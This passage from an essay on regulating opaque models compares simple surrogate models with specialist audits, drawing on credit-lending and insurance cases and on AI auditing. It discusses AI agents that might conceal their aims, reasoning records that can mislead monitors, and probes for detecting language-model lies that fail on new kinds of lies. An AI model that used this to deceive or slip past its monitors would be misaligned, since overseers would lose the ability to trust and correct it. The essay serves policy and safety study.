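*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compared similar options for credit card lending, using about 300,000 credit files. The lender wanted to predict repayment accurately. The regulator also wanted to reduce the gap in average scores between minority and other applicants. The complex model was a GBM with 518 variables, and the simple one was a linear regression with five.

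To regulate the GBM, the regulator chose five variables, fitted a simple regression to the GBM's scores, and required the coefficients to match set values. The lender could otherwise build any model it liked. The five variables were good predictors of repayment in the "general" version and of whether an applicant belonged to a minority in the "targeted" version. The table shows the resulting gap in approval rates and the increase in prediction error over an unregulated GBM.

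| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| GBM, unregulated | 4.5 | – |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.8 | 18% |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 22% |
| GBM with a general summary | 0.9 | 10% |
| GBM with a targeted check | About 0 | 10% |

The targeted check almost eliminated the gap and reduced accuracy about half as much as the simple models did. However, a five-variable regression is a weak baseline. Insurers file GLMs with many more factors, and a legible model of that size would probably have lost less accuracy.

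In Blattner and colleagues' theory, a simple model is the better choice only if the disagreement between the company and the regulator is harder to describe than the regulator's own ideal model. In lending, the disagreement was easy to describe, so the targeted check was the better choice. With an AI agent that might conceal its aims, the disagreement could be very hard to describe, which favors a simple model. But nobody can describe the ideal general assistant in simple terms either, so the theory gives little guidance there.

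It matters whether a company has to use the surrogate to make its decisions. Zhang proves that a company earns more by fitting a simple rule directly to its data than by simplifying an opaque model afterwards. So if regulators want the company to use a surrogate for its decisions, they should let it build the best legible model it can, by any method. If the company keeps using the opaque model, Rudin's objection that explanations can mislead applies. A reasoning record can also mislead, but a reviewer can partly compensate by asking follow-up questions, which OpenAI found improved monitoring.

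Specialist audits suit advanced AI best in one respect, because they don't require anyone to build a simpler equivalent. Goyal and colleagues tested what auditors need by training small neural networks, called probes, to examine other models. On two of their tasks, they scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bad response above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

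What a probe needed depended on the task. For measuring unfairness between groups, more queries helped much more than access to the model's internals. That fits the Maryland case, where reporters found Allstate's pattern from the proposed premiums alone. But when a dishonest company answered the auditor with the model's response to another input, a probe limited to yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5 however many queries it made. Doing better required access to more of the model.

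With full access and the most data, probes built to detect lies by language models averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on new types. On one new type, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing, and more training data often made the results on new types worse. An auditor who tested only the familiar type would have reported a nearly perfect detector. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes the problem of verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms as "largely unsolved", even for models with public weights. AI auditors also lack an equivalent of the physics that Florida's hurricane specialists can check a model against.

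Audits can also keep the public out. In *Commissioner Lara Proposes Minimal Oversight, Secrecy of Black-Box Wildfire Insurance Models*, Consumer Watchdog objected to California's plan for reviewing wildfire models partly because outsiders would have to sign nondisclosure agreements to see how a model affects prices. A GLM in a public filing avoids this problem because anyone can check it.

Auditors depend on what the company lets them see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for "deep, secure access to non-public information". The only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach had much less access than that. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Maryland's insurance department, by contrast,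 got data on every customer affected by Allstate's plan, and Allstate needed the department's approval before charging the new prices.
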